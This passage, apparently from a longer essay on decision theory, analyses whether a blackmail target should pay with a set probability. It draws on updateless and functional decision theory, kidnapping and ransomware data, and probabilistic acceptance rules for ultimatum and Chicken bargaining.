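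The countess might have the same difficulty. Suppose she knows whether the police are already watching the baron, which affects how much he would lose by carrying out his threat. When she refuses, other blackmailers can't tell whether her coin landed on refusal or whether she knew this baron would lose too much by exposing her. A target without such private knowledge has less to worry about. Even then, the record in Pei's model gains a new act every period, while the target's record gains nothing when a blackmailer stays away.

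A record can also mix payments and refusals without any commitment to a coin. Li and Pei (2020), in *Equilibrium Behaviors in Repeated Games*, study patient players whose opponents think they might be committed to a single act, such as an established company that might always fight new competitors. Such a company can fight less often and still do as well as one that always fights. Li and Pei calculate the lowest rate at which it can fight in equilibrium. They find that a small subsidy to new competitors makes the company fight more often, and a large one makes it give up fighting. Similarly, as the gain from blackmail grows, the target should at first have to refuse more often to keep blackmailers away, and eventually deterrence may no longer be worthwhile.

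### Proving the odds without a record

If the target is a program, it could publish its source code. A blackmailer could then read q from the code but could not predict the toss as long as the random number came from outside the program.

This works best if reading the code costs nothing. Kovařík and colleagues show why with a game in which Alice decides whether to lend money to Bob, who sends a robot to act for him. If the robot cooperates, Alice and Bob each gain 20. If it steals the money, she loses 100 and he gains 100. By the threshold formula, she should lend if the chance of cooperation is above 100/120, or about 83%. Bob would therefore choose a robot that cooperates about 83% of the time, which leaves Alice with no profit to cover the cost of analysing it. So she doesn't analyse it, Bob has no reason to send a robot that cooperates at all, and she refuses to lend. Kovařík and colleagues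 prove that paying to learn the odds doesn't help in any game where the robot sees Alice's move before it acts.

Blackmail has this structure, because the target responds after seeing the threat. A blackmailer who expects to find q just under the threshold gains nothing by looking, so she won't look if it takes any effort. If nobody looks, a target that considers only the effects of its policy may as well pay whenever it happens to be threatened, and a blackmailer who realizes this will start making threats. An updateless target would have reason to keep q low if the blackmailer could work out its policy by reasoning about it instead of reading its code. Otherwise, the target should make its code as easy to check as possible. Kovařík and colleagues suggest that Bob could likewise make his robot easier to understand, or pay part of the cost of analysing it, although Alice would still be tempted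 to analyse it carelessly.

People have no source code to publish, but they can announce their odds. *Probabilistic Negotiation*, a LessWrong post, describes how its author did this before an annual performance review. The author told their boss that the probability of their staying would be 100% after the highest rating, 90% after an average one, 70% after a below-average one and 50% if the company put them on a performance improvement plan. They got an average rating, rolled a 6 on a ten-sided die, and stayed.

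A reader asked whether the boss had watched the roll. The author said no, because a low roll would have given the company more notice of the author's departure than they wanted to give. They had offered to prepare a random seed in advance and "hash" it, but the boss didn't think this was necessary. The author could have given the boss the hash, a kind of digital fingerprint, before the review and revealed the secret seed afterwards, so the boss could check that the two matched.

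A target could use the same method to prove that it hadn't changed its coin after seeing the result. But the fingerprint wouldn't show whether the target had tried several seeds and kept the one it liked best. A blackmailer who stole the seed could also predict the toss. A public lottery drawn after the threat arrives would be safer, because neither side can control or predict it.

If others can check the coin, the target needs a much shorter record. Suppose the countess announces that she will pay nine times in ten but secretly intends to pay every time. Without a public coin, only a long series of payments would expose her. With a public coin, she is exposed the first time she pays when the coin tells her to refuse, which takes ten threats on average. But observers can check her only if they hear about the threats, and someone with a secret to protect may not want others to know she is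 being blackmailed.

### Evidence from kidnapping and ransomware

These methods matter only if people who make threats pay attention to the odds of payment. Harvey Lapan and Todd Sandler's 1988 model explains when a pledge not to negotiate should deter hostage-takers, but we have to look at actual kidnappings to learn how far hostage-takers believe such pledges.

Brandt, George and Sandler (2016), in *Why concessions should not be made to terrorist kidnappers*, divided countries into three groups according to how often they made concessions. Using a statistical model in which the rate of kidnapping can jump at unknown dates, they estimated that kidnappers' successes in negotiations led to between 26% and 57% more kidnappings from 1978 to 2013, and between 64% and 87% more from 2001 to 2013.

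This suggests that kidnappers respond to payments even when governments don't announce their policies. It doesn't show that they can distinguish one low probability of payment from another, as a target using a coin would need them to. Jenkins quotes concession rates of 10.7% for American hostages and 23.8% for those from countries known to pay. Someone relying only on the record would need about 65 cases from each group to be reasonably sure that even these rates differed. A single gang is unlikely to have that much information.

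The United States has also made its own record hard to interpret. Jenkins recalls that it secretly sold arms to Iran in the 1980s, against its own policy, to free hostages in Lebanon, and that it has never stopped private citizens from negotiating and paying ransoms. RAND's research in the early 1970s found little correlation between governments' negotiating policies and whether more kidnappings occurred.

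New America's *To Pay Ransom or Not to Pay Ransom?* (2017) also found no clear link between a country's ransom policy and the number of its citizens taken hostage. The think tank used public sources to compile a database of 1,185 Westerners whom terrorists, militants and pirates had taken hostage abroad since 2001, including 225 Americans, 148 Italians, 143 French and 137 British. The United States and Britain refused to make concessions, while France was known to pay. These totals are hard to interpret without knowing how many people from each country were living or working in dangerous places. New America attributes most kidnappings to general instability in countries such as Iraq, Syria and Yemen.

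The hostages' fates differed much more. Jihadist groups freed 81% of hostages from European Union countries other than Britain, compared with 33% of British hostages and 25% of Americans. If kidnappers had chosen victims by the chance of a ransom, they should have strongly preferred continental Europeans. Perhaps they did, and the totals don't show it. Or they may have seized whichever foreigners they could find and learned their nationality later, in which case no country's ransom policy could have protected its own citizens from capture.

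Sandler interprets the American figures differently. In the University of Texas press release *Study says paying terrorist kidnappers doesn't pay off* (2016), he acknowledges that the United States had the most victims, 84 since 2001, but says there would have been many more if it had paid. In his view, groups kept kidnapping Americans and Britons for publicity, which makes these kidnappers largely unresponsive in the terms used here. That would be a reason to pay some of them only if paying didn't attract others who wanted money, and Brandt and colleagues' results suggest it would.

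France comes closest to showing what happens when one country changes its policy. After a failed rescue attempt in 2010, its government resolved to pay fewer ransoms and attempt more rescues. New America counts 16 deaths of French hostages, 12 of them after that attempt. But France did not stop paying altogether, and some of the hostages died in rescue attempts or in reprisals for them. The deaths show how much a tougher policy can harm hostages already taken, but not whether it prevented other kidnappings.

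Ransomware gangs have a better chance of learning the odds, because they attack many victims and know how many of them paid. Outsiders have had much less evidence. *On the Economics of Ransomware* (2017) cites an IBM survey of 600 American business leaders in which 70% of executives reported that ransoms had been paid, and another survey in which 96% of victims had not paid. By Galinkin's figures, attackers who collected the lower ransom would break even if 4.6% of the victims whose data they encrypted paid. A would-be attacker would therefore expect a large profit based on the first survey, but might expect a small loss based on the second.

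A law can commit a whole group of targets to a q of zero, and anyone can read it. In 2022, North Carolina and Florida became the first American states to ban government bodies from paying ransomware gangs, according to The Record's *An inside look into states' efforts to ban gov't ransomware payments* (2022). One expert told StateScoop that attackers might respond by targeting organizations that could still pay.

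A difference between the two laws could help researchers test this. North Carolina's covers schools and the state university, but Florida's excludes educational institutions. If gangs pay attention to such laws, attacks on Florida's schools should rise compared with attacks on its other public bodies, and North Carolina should show no such difference. Even a clear result would only show that criminals respond to a ban on paying. To find out whether they would respond to a coin, someone would have to announce one and be attacked often enough for the odds to become apparent.

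## Would the agent obey the coin once the threat has arrived?

Suppose the countess has resolved to pay nine threats in ten, and an unresponsive baron threatens her anyway. If she tosses her coin and follows it, she loses 10 with probability 0.9 and 100 with probability 0.1, which is 19 on average. If she pays without tossing the coin, she loses 10, so she would rather not toss it once the threat has arrived. But every figure given so far for the coin's benefits assumes that she tosses it and follows the result.

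### Mixing without indifference

Players in game theory often choose at random, usually without this trouble. Icard (2019), in *Why Be Random?*, gives the example of a penalty kick, where the kicker wants to shoot to one side while the goalkeeper dives to the other. In the only Nash equilibrium, each picks left or right with equal probability. The kicker is then equally likely to score on either side, so he or she loses nothing by following a coin, whichever way it lands.

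Plommer (2015), in *A New Problem with Mixed Decisions*, describes a game show that works the same way with uneven odds. One of two closed boxes holds $100, and a contestant who opens box A gets an extra $10. The host can predict how likely she is to open A, but not which box she will open. If she is more than 55% likely to open A, he puts the money in B, and if she is less than 55% likely, he puts it in A. If she is exactly 55% likely, he puts it in A 45% of the time. Either box then gets her $55 on average, so she has no reason to abandon her odds.

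At the threshold, the countess's coin makes the baron indifferent about blackmailing her, but she still prefers to pay once she has the letter. She loses 10 if she pays and 100 if she refuses, whatever odds she chose and whatever the baron believed about them.

If no baron ever makes an unprofitable threat, her policy is still part of a Nash equilibrium, but only because she never has to carry it out. If 5% of barons are unresponsive, it isn't, because she could cut her average loss from 0.95 to 0.5 by always paying, holding the barons' behavior fixed. She would gain even more by switching from flat refusal, which has an average loss of 5, so both policies depend on commitment.

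Plommer describes one contestant who wants to disobey her coin. If the host can foresee which box she will actually open, then as soon as the coin has picked A, she expects the money to be in B and wants to switch. Her problem comes from the host's foresight, whereas the countess wants to disobey her coin even when the baron knows only the odds.

### Skipping the toss and tossing again

Before the toss, the countess can save 9 on average by paying without tossing. If the coin lands on refusal, she can save 90 by paying anyway. She could also toss again, which seems more respectable because she still leaves the decision to chance. A second toss would reduce her expected loss from 100 to 19. But if it also lands on refusal, she has the same reason to toss a third time.

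If a baron knows the agent's odds and expects her to toss once more when the coin lands on refusal, he expects her to pay 99% of the time. Threatening her then gains him an average of 8.9, whereas he would lose an average of 1 if she kept to her first toss. If he expects her to keep tossing until the coin lands on payment, she is in effect certain to pay, so he makes the threat. The coin then deters no baron, and she loses at least 10 to each one she meets.

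She could plan for a second toss by using a coin that lands on payment just under 70% of the time. At least one of two tosses would then land on payment just under 91% of the time, which still deters the baron. But this gains her nothing over a single toss of a better-chosen coin, and she would be just as tempted to toss a third time.

She doesn't have to obey the coin every time, though. Suppose that when the coin lands on refusal, she gives in anyway with probability s. Her true probability of paying is then q + (1 − q)s. If she aims for 90%, she stays under the threshold only if s is below about 9%. If she aims for 77%, which suited her when barons could only estimate her odds, she could give in to up to 60% of the threats she is supposed to refuse. The mayor's limit is much stricter, since he must give in less than 4.8% of the time even if he means never to pay.

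A bond like the mayor's could strengthen her resolve, but she would have to forfeit it only if she paid after the coin had come up for refusing. The lawyer holding the bond would therefore need to see the toss, whereas a lawyer enforcing a flat rule only needs to find out whether she paid.

### What an updateless agent computes

A UDT agent settles the question before any threat arrives, by choosing the probability of paying that minimizes its average loss under its prior beliefs. For a countess who thinks 5% of barons are unresponsive, that probability is just under 90.9%, and her average loss is 0.9.

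A deterministic program can't carry out such a policy on its own, because it always gives the same answer to the same letter. Its probability of paying is therefore either 0 or 1. To pay with any other probability, it needs an outside source of chance and has to observe the result. Suppose the countess keeps an urn with nine white balls and one black, and draws one when a letter comes. Her policy is to pay if the ball is white and refuse if it is black. The policy itself is deterministic, as in the model MacDermott and colleagues suggest.

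Drawing again is another act that a policy could assign to the black ball. If the countess followed a policy of drawing until a white ball appeared, she would pay with probability 1. She can see before any letter arrives that she would lose 10 this way, so she rejects the policy. When she later holds a letter and a black ball, she takes the act that the best policy assigns to that observation, which is to refuse. As Yudkowsky and Soares argue, an FDT agent doesn't need a bond to refuse a letter, and the same is true of obeying the black ball.

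When the countess refuses, she loses as much as she would under a flat rule of never paying. Suppose she meets a thousand potential barons, 50 of them unresponsive. If she never pays, she refuses 50 times and loses 5,000. With the urn she pays about 45 times and refuses about five, losing 950 in total. Each time she refuses, she loses 90 more than if she had paid, and Schwarz's objection, that someone already threatened can no longer avoid the threat, applies to all five refusals. These may be harder to carry out than the fifty, because she has paid 45 other barons just like the five she refuses and can't tell herself, as a countess who never pays can, that she treats all blackmailers alike.

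### Choosing one answer at a time

FDT as Yudkowsky and Soares published it is less suited to this than UDT. Their formula takes one observation and finds the best act for the agent's procedure to return on it. The agent only has beliefs about what the procedure would do on other observations. In the version of Newcomb's problem they work through, where both boxes are transparent, an agent that sees a full box must estimate what it would do on seeing an empty one, but any estimate leads to the same choice.

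With the urn, the countess's choice depends on what she expects to do on the other color. Take e = 5% and suppose she has drawn the black ball. If she expects to pay on white, she refuses, because refusing keeps her paying probability at 90%, with an average loss of 0.95, while paying would raise it to 100% and cost her 10. If she expects to refuse on white, she pays, because that gives her a paying probability of 10% and an average loss of 4.55, which is better than the 5 she would lose by never paying. If she instead draws a white ball and expects to pay on black, she refuses, because paying on both colors would attract every baron.

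Two patterns of behavior are therefore stable when she chooses one answer at a time. In one, she pays on white and refuses on black. In the other, she refuses on white and pays on black. She loses nearly five times as much this way, but she can't reduce the loss by changing her answer for only one color.

An agent that chooses a whole policy compares all the combinations at once and picks the best one. Yudkowsky and Soares, who prefer this version of FDT, think it makes a difference only in problems with several agents. Blackmail with a coin is such a problem, so anyone who wants an FDT agent to randomize well should use this version.

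### Which precommitment?

Yudkowsky and Soares conclude that FDT agents always act as they would have precommitted to act. Whether a target with a coin would obey it depends on what the target believed when it would have made the commitment. The table shows the countess's best policy for different shares of unresponsive barons, with her average loss in brackets.

| Share of unresponsive barons (e) | Best policy without a coin | Best policy with a coin |
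|---|---|---|
| 0 | Never pay (0) | Any q below 90.9% (0) |
| 5% | Never pay (5) | q just under 90.9% (0.9) |
| 20% | Always pay (10) | q just under 90.9% (3.6) |
| 50% | Always pay (10) | q just under 90.9% (9.1) |
| 60% | Always pay (10) | Always pay (10) |

In the top row, UDT doesn't determine what the agent does. Two countesses who thought unprofitable threats impossible could both follow the theory, even if one refused every baron and the other paid nine in ten. If a threat came anyway, the first would lose 100 and the second would lose 19 on average.

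The date of the imagined commitment matters too. Suppose 5% of barons are unresponsive, and a baron studies the countess in March and decides in April whether to threaten her. In February she would commit to the coin. In April, if she considered only what her commitment could still cause, she would treat the chance of a threat as fixed at 5% and commit to always paying, which would cost her 0.5 on average instead of 0.9. To choose the coin, she must either imagine committing before the baron's forecast or treat that forecast as depending on her choice, as UDT and FDT agents do.

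Committing earlier isn't always better. Someone who committed before knowing whether they would be the countess or the baron, with an even chance of each and no reason to favor either role, would commit to paying. A payment only moves 10 from one to the other, while both lose 100 if there is exposure, so this person would lose nothing on average by always paying, about 0.5 by using the coin, and 5 by never paying. Few people would want to decide how to respond to blackmail from such an early standpoint, but the advice to do what looked best before one's observations does not by itself rule it out.

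### Revising the prior

The countess may also have overlooked something when she chose her policy. According to LessWrong's entry *Open-Minded Updatelessness* (2026), ordinary UDT works well when the agent's prior gives its actual situation a high probability, but in some senses the agent does not learn.

Macé, Clifton and Kollin (2023), in *Open-minded updatelessness*, study this with a game of Chicken. Alice faces a predictor who decides first whether to swerve or drive straight. A normal predictor swerves if he foresees that she won't. A "crazy" predictor drives straight whatever her policy is, much like an unresponsive blackmailer. Alice loses 1 if she gives way and 10 if they crash, so her best policy is to give way if the chance that the predictor is crazy exceeds 10%. The same 10% threshold applies to the countess when she has no coin.

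Suppose it never occurred to Alice that the predictor might be crazy until she saw him driving at her. If she is "closed-minded", she ignores the new idea and drives on. If she is "open-minded", she asks what probability she should have given it at the start, and switches to the policy that would have been best with that prior. She doesn't treat the oncoming car as evidence about which kind of predictor she faces. If she did, she would be doing ordinary updating, and would give way.

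A normal predictor can exploit this open-mindedness by driving on. Alice then thinks of crazy predictors, decides she should have given them more than a 10% chance, and gives way. Macé and colleagues show that an agent can't always both avoid such exploitation and follow the policy that looks best from its revised starting point. They would accept some exploitation. They also define an alternative agent that revises its policy only when doing so would not make it exploitable, but this agent may keep to a policy it now thinks was bad from the start.

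They consider only the choice between giving way and driving on. A coin would often spare the countess this dilemma. Suppose she planned never to pay, but on getting a threat realizes that she should have allowed for 20% of barons being unresponsive. Without a coin she would switch to always paying, and a profit-seeking baron who foresaw this would threaten her just to make her think of unresponsive barons. With a coin she switches to paying just under 90.9% of the time, and he still expects to lose. He can exploit her only if her revised estimate of the unresponsive share is above 55%. A coin gives the mayor almost no protection of this kind, because it barely raises the corresponding limit for him.

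But revising the prior gives the countess a third way to avoid obeying her coin. Once she has drawn the black ball, she has a strong motive to conclude that she should have put the share of unresponsive barons at 60% all along. Macé and colleagues leave open how an agent should set its revised prior, but they suggest principles it can apply to whatever possibilities it has thought of, such as considering how blackmailers come to reason as they do. These principles help here only if they give the same figure before and after the draw.

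*Geometric UDT* (Demski 2025) offers a more definite procedure. The agent chooses its policy by treating its hypotheses as parties to a bargain. If the bargain fails, it does what an agent that updates on its observations would do, which in blackmail is to pay. The bargain maximizes the product of the hypotheses' gains over that default. The agent then behaves as if it had a "fair" prior, which may differ from its actual one. Demski's main example is an artificial intelligence that doesn't know which of two things people value, but he thinks the method also applies to uncertainty about the right prior.

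Suppose the countess is unsure whether 5% or 40% of barons are unresponsive. By default she loses 10 under either hypothesis. Never paying would reduce her loss to 5 under the first but raise it to 40 under the second, so the bargain rules it out. The coin would reduce her loss to 0.9 under the first and 7.3 under the second, so the bargain settles on the coin. But if one of her hypotheses is that every baron is unresponsive, always paying is already her best policy under that hypothesis. The coin would increase her loss there, so no bargain is possible and she pays.

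### When can it be rational to toss a coin at all?

Icard quotes the economist Robert Aumann, who found it hard to accept that "serious people would base important decisions on the flip of a coin". A simple argument supports Aumann. If the state of the world doesn't depend on how an agent chooses, the expected value of randomizing between two acts is a weighted average of their expected values, so it can't exceed the larger one. An agent with a definite probability for each state can therefore always do at least as well by picking the better act.

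The argument fully applies to the countess once she has her letter. The coin's expected loss of 19 lies between 10 and 100, so she would do better to pay. The argument fails before the letter comes, because whether a baron writes depends on her odds. With e = 5%, never paying costs 5 and always paying costs 10, so by averaging, paying nine times in ten should cost 9.5, but it actually costs 0.95. Icard explicitly sets aside cases where an adversary learns the agent's odds before acting, and agrees that randomizing is obviously worthwhile in them.

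He finds two good reasons to randomize in other cases. One is lack of time to think, when the best option the agent has found so far happens to involve chance. The other is limited memory. Suppose a driver will pass 35 stop signs, each with a 10% chance of a patrol officer who will fine the driver 20 for not stopping. Wear on the car compounds, so stopping K times costs 1.1 to the power K. The best plan is to stop at 32 signs and skip any three. A driver who can't remember earlier signs can't keep count, and does better by skipping each sign with a probability of about 10% than by always stopping or never stopping.

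The countess needs a coin because its result is unpredictable. If she instead kept count and refused every tenth threat, a baron who also kept count would threaten her only on the other nine occasions.

Game theorists had already noticed the connection with memory. Icard cites Isbell's work from 1957 and a 1997 paper by Piccione and Rubinstein, whose best-known example is an absent-minded driver. The driver's road has two identical exits, and when he reaches one, he can't remember whether he has already passed the other. Leaving at the first is worth 0, leaving at the second is worth 4, and driving past both is worth 1. He gets 0 if he always exits and 1 if he never does.

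If he tosses a coin at home to choose between those two plans, he is using a mixed strategy, a random choice among complete plans, and he can't earn more than 1 on average. With a behavioral strategy, he instead tosses a coin at each exit. If he drives on with probability 2/3 each time, he earns 4/3 on average, because he now has some chance of passing the first exit and taking the second. By Kuhn's theorem, the two kinds of strategy can achieve the same results whenever players remember everything they have seen and done.

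At either exit, the driver has no reason to disobey his coin if he takes his behavior at the other exit as given. Since he always reaches the first exit and reaches the second two thirds of the time, there is a 60% chance that he is at the first. Leaving is worth 1.6 on average, because it gives him a 40% chance of 4. Driving on is worth 2 at the first exit and 1 at the second, which also averages 1.6, so he is indifferent, like the contestant with her two boxes.

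A countess who receives one threat and remembers what she has decided faces the same odds whether she tosses the coin in advance or when the threat arrives. The timing matters if a blackmailer runs a copy of the target, because the target may be unable to tell whether it is the copy or the original, much as the driver can't tell which exit he has reached. Unlike the driver, who gains when his two tosses differ, the target loses when its toss differs from its copy's, so it does better if they share a single toss.

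## How does the rule apply to unfair offers and hard bargains?

The best-known version of choosing at random whether to pay comes from bargaining. A buyer offered an inflated price faces much the same choice as a blackmailed countess, because agreeing rewards the demand and refusing leaves both sides worse off. But a buyer and a seller can honestly disagree about what price is fair, which changes how often the buyer should give in.

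### Where the rule came from

Yudkowsky's *Cooperating with agents with different ideas of fairness, while resisting exploitation* (2013) describes two programs that can read each other's code and are about to play four rounds of the prisoner's dilemma. In each round, both get 3 if they cooperate and 2 if they defect. If only one defects, it gets 5 and the other gets 0. Cooperating throughout gives each program 12, and defecting throughout gives each 8. Suppose the other program will cooperate only if you let it defect once, so that you get 9 and it gets 14. Agreeing would get you 1 more than defecting throughout. But if you agreed, anyone who could read your code would offer you only this bargain, so Yudkowsky thinks you should refuse.

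Refusing every unequal deal is wasteful if the other side sincerely thinks that 11 for you and 13 for itself is fair. Yudkowsky proposes settling for something like 10 for you and 11 for it. Both of you do better than 8, but the other side gets less than the 12 it would have had under your idea of fairness, so it gains nothing by having a different idea of fairness. In general, he advises accepting an unfair bargain only if the other side also ends up worse off than in the bargain you consider fair.

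In the comments, Stuart Armstrong proposed giving each side what the other thinks it deserves, so here you would get 11 and the other program would get 12. Both do better than under Yudkowsky's compromise. But the other program now gets 12 no matter how little it thinks you deserve, and one reader pointed out that even slight spite would lead it to leave you as little as possible. Yudkowsky added that if a few agents in the population accept less than a fair share, others will shift their ideas of fairness to profit from them unless they lose something by doing so.

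The 2013 post does not mention randomizing, and it notes that its definition of an unexploitable agent rules out giving in to blackmail. Randomizing lets you accept an unfair deal some of the time. If you accept the deal of 9 and 14 with probability p, and both programs otherwise defect throughout, the other program averages 8 + 6p. That is less than 12 as long as p is below two thirds, so you could accept just under two thirds of the time and average almost 8.7 instead of 8. The countess's coin also satisfies Yudkowsky's condition, because the baron does worse by threatening her than by leaving her alone. *Cooperative Oracles*, a 2017 post, formalizes the idea by giving each player a "fair set" of outcomes that do not count as exploiting it.

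A commenter in Armstrong's July 2013 discussion thread *Semi open thread blackmail* had already suggested using a coin to respond to blackmail. If publishing the letters would cost the baron X and the payment would bring him Y, the commenter advised the countess to refuse with a probability above 1 − X/Y, which means paying with a probability below X/Y. Randomizing is the right idea, but this formula allows too many payments. The mayor could pay almost one threat in 20, although the blackmailer already breaks even at one in 21. For the countess, X/Y is 100/10, so she could pay every time. The formula would be correct for a blackmailer who bears the cost whether or not the target pays, for example because he has to hire a detective before making any threat.

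### Dividing ten dollars

In the ultimatum game, a proposer suggests how to divide $10 and a responder accepts or rejects the offer. If the responder rejects it, neither gets anything. Backward reasoning from the last move implies that a responder who cares only about money should accept $1, so the proposer should offer $1.

In Yudkowsky's novel *planecrash*, children in an unusually rational society learn a different answer while dividing 12 pieces of candy. If the proposer offers 5 pieces and keeps 7, the responder should accept with a probability slightly below 6/7. The proposer then expects slightly less than the 6 pieces an even split would have given. The children learn not to think of a rejection as retaliation. The proposer may have made an honest mistake about what was fair, so the responder rejects only often enough to make the unfair offer unprofitable.

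The same reasoning works for $10. If the responder accepts an offer of x dollars with probability p, the proposer gets p(10 − x) on average. This is less than the fair $5 when

p < 5/(10 − x).

The responder should therefore accept $4 with probability just under 5/6, and $1 with probability just under 5/9. These thresholds are calculated in the same way as the blackmail threshold, with the fair split replacing "no threat" as the baseline. Compared with the fair split, a proposer who offers $4 gains $1 if the responder accepts and loses $5 if the responder rejects, so the threshold is 5/(1 + 5) = 5/6.

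When Mikhail Samin set out the rule in a 2024 post, a reader suggested a simpler one, which is to accept with a probability equal to the share offered. The table compares the two rules with what people did in a study that Yudkowsky quotes in *Ultimatum Game* (2016).

| Offer to the responder | Acceptance under the *planecrash* rule | Acceptance equal to the share | Acceptance by people |
|---|---|---|---|
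| $5 | 100% | 50% | 96% |
| $4 | just under 83% | 40% | 79% |
| $3 | just under 71% | 30% | 45% |
| $2 | just under 63% | 20% | 27% |
| $1 | just under 56% | 10% | 20% |

The reader's rule also encourages fair offers, since the proposer's average payoff of x(10 − x)/10 is highest at $5. But the responder rejects even a $5 offer half the time, so two fair players would lose half the money on average. For an offer of $4, the responder averages $1.60 under this rule and $3.33 under the *planecrash* rule. Samin replied that the *planecrash* rule is better because the responder accepts as often as possible without becoming exploitable.

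Yudkowsky's 2016 page, which predates the novel, adds a small margin by raising 5/(10 − x) to the power 1.01. A proposer then loses about one cent on average by offering $4 instead of $5, and about three cents by offering $1. This loss deters low offers only if the proposer knows exactly which rule the responder follows. Suppose most responders accept $3 70% of the time, which gives the proposer $4.90 on average, but some are "doves" who accept it 90% of the time, which gives the proposer $6.30. Yudkowsky calculates that if more than one responder in 14 is a dove, a proposer who can't tell them apart does better by offering everyone $3. He suggests that this may be why people reject low offers more often than his formula recommends.

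A reader of *Probabilistic Negotiation* asked why the responder should be satisfied with half, and suggested accepting with a probability equal to the square of the responder's share. The proposer would then do best by offering two thirds of the money, which the responder would accept only four times in nine. The responder would average about $2.96, less than the $5 from an even split. A better-designed curve could extract almost everything from a proposer who simply takes the best terms available, but a proposer can also randomize. Samin points out that someone who thinks $5 is fair and meets a responder who rejects anything below $6 can offer $6 slightly less than five times in six. The responder then averages just under $5 and gains nothing by demanding $6.

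### A game of Chicken

Samin's main contribution was to apply the rule to threats in general. His example is a game of Chicken, like Alice's against the predictor. If neither driver swerves, both lose 100. If only one swerves, that driver loses 1 and the other gains 5. If both swerve, neither gains or loses. He assumes the fair solution is to toss a coin to decide who swerves, which is worth (5 − 1)/2, or 2, to each on average.

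If the other driver refuses the coin toss and commits to driving on, you can swerve with probability p. The other driver then averages 5p − 100(1 − p), which is less than the coin toss's average of 2 as long as p is below 102/105, or about 97.1%. If you swerve 97% of the time, the other driver averages 1.85, which is 0.15 less than with the coin toss. You lose about 4 on average, mostly because of the 3% chance of a crash.

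Samin compares this with losing 100 by never swerving. The comparison holds if your opponent will drive on whatever you do. An opponent who would back down if you firmly refused to swerve will also back down when faced with the coin, and the two of you can then toss for it as planned. If you always swerved, you would lose only 1 against the stubborn driver, but you would give every other driver a reason to be stubborn.

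The answer depends on what you consider fair. If you thought it fair for both drivers to swerve, the other driver's fair payoff would be 0 and the limit would be 100/105, or about 95.2%. This small change in the limit raises the chance of a crash from about 3% to about 5%, and your average loss from about 4 to nearly 6.

### The choice of baseline

In plain blackmail, the baseline is that the blackmailer leaves the target alone. In bargaining, the responder measures the proposer's gain against a fair deal, and the two sides may disagree about what is fair. If the responder believes F dollars out of $10 is a fair share, the limit on the probability of accepting an offer of x dollars becomes (10 − F)/(10 − x).

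| Offer | Responder thinks $4 is fair | Responder thinks $5 is fair | Responder thinks $6 is fair |
|---|---|---|---|
| $5 | 100% | 100% | 80% |
| $4 | 100% | 83% | 67% |
| $3 | 86% | 71% | 57% |
| $2 | 75% | 63% | 50% |
| $1 | 67% | 56% | 44% |

Even an equal split can be unfair. In the novel, the children also earn candy by solving puzzles in pairs, and sometimes one child has to work harder. Suppose the work is as unpleasant as losing 3 pieces for one child and 1 for the other. The 12 pieces they earn are then a net gain of 8. Splitting this gain equally would give the harder worker 7 pieces and the other child 5. Splitting the candy in proportion to effort would give them 9 and 3. If the child who did less proposes 6 each, the harder worker should accept just under five times in six by the first standard, but just under half the time by the second.

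People seem to take the baseline into account as well. Yudkowsky cites experiments in which responders were far more likely to accept $2 if the rules prevented the proposer from offering more. This makes sense if responders reject low offers to discourage proposers who could have been more generous, but a simple dislike of unequal outcomes would not explain it.

Updateless reasoning alone does not determine the fair share. Yudkowsky notes that a CDT proposer who could predict an updateless responder would offer $9 if the responder would reject anything less. The policy that looks best in advance against such a proposer is therefore to demand $9, not $5. When both players are updateless, each would like the other to adapt, and Yudkowsky says that nobody has formally derived a solution. He suggests $5 because it is the party's Shapley value, the average amount it adds to the groups it might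 join. He also argues that if everyone else treats a certain share as fair, nobody gains by claiming more or settling for less. This explains why a standard of fairness might last once people have it, but not why they should adopt that particular standard.

### Threats, offers and mortgages

Armstrong's *Extortion and trade negotiations* tries to separate extortion from trade negotiation by comparing each outcome with a default in which the extorter does nothing. In extortion, giving in is worse for the victim than the default, and resisting is worse than the default for both sides if the extorter carries out the threat. In a trade negotiation, each side threatens to walk away, which would only leave the other where it started. Ellsberg (1968), in *The Theory and Practice of Blackmail*, also treats it as typical that carrying out a threat harms the person making it, and observes that this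 makes threats hard to believe.

But people dispute the default. Armstrong writes that in the Cuban missile crisis, the Americans took the default to be a Cuba without nuclear missiles, while the Soviets thought countries were entitled to station missiles on their allies' territory, as the United States did in Turkey. When a company proposes a pay cut, the union may take current pay as the default, while managers in a declining industry may think pay should fall with profits. A photographer who sells a couple the pictures that reveal their affair looks like a blackmailer, but may have caught them by accident while photographing someone else, and may be charging for pictures that could have been sold elsewhere.

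Contracts and customs often settle whether an offer counts as blackmail. In *Semi open thread blackmail*, a manufacturer agrees to build a car for £100, and neither side specifies the color, because black paint costs £1 and green paint £150. The manufacturer then threatens to paint the car green unless the buyer pays another £10. If both sides took black for granted, the manufacturer gains £10 if the buyer pays and loses £149 by carrying out the threat, so the buyer can safely pay just under 94% of the time. In another example from the thread, one member of a couple says, "If you do the dishes, I will do the laundry." This is an ordinary offer when nobody knows whose turn it is. But if the speaker always does the laundry, refusing to do it until the other washes the dishes looks more like blackmail. One reader objected that this is closer to theft, since the speaker gains by not doing the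 laundry.

In an earlier LessWrong discussion, Vladimir Nesov raised a deeper difficulty, which is that by the time someone has to answer a threat, the default is no longer possible and can't be inferred from the payoffs of the remaining options. He suspected that blackmail isn't a basic kind of decision problem. He hypothesized that the mind concludes, by some process we don't understand, that it should not cooperate, and that we experience this conclusion as the feeling of being blackmailed.

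A reader of Armstrong's essay suggested a test based on the effects of a policy instead. A target of extortion is better off if others know it never gives in, while a potential trading partner is better off if others know it is willing to trade. This test suits an updateless agent, which compares such policies anyway. Armstrong liked the test but thought it could be hard to apply honestly, since it requires knowing what the other party would have done if it had expected a different response.

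Mortgages show why the test is useful. One of Samin's readers warned that anyone who ignored all threats would also ignore "pay your mortgage or we'll repossess your house". Suppose a bank is owed 100 and can recover 80 by selling the house. Repossession is worse for the bank than repayment, but much better than letting the borrower stay without paying. The bank therefore loses nothing by carrying out its warning, compared with never having made it. The threshold formula is useful only when refusing can deter the other side, and this bank will repossess the house anyway, so a borrower with the money should pay. Applying the formula here, with k set to zero, would give a threshold of zero and wrongly imply that the borrower should never pay. Samin agreed that the borrower should pay, and gave a similar reason for paying rent, since a landlord evicts a non-paying tenant to find one who will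 pay.

### Is rejecting an unfair offer a threat?

In 2026, a LessWrong post argued that two pieces of advice popular on the forum, never to give in to threats and to reject unfair offers, contradict each other. Suppose you are splitting $10 and are about to offer $1, and the responder announces that they will reject anything below $5, leaving you both with nothing. This sounds like a threat, because rejecting your offer would cost the responder $1 and the only reason to announce it is to change your offer. If nobody should give in to threats, you should ignore the announcement, but then the responder gains nothing by rejecting unfair offers.

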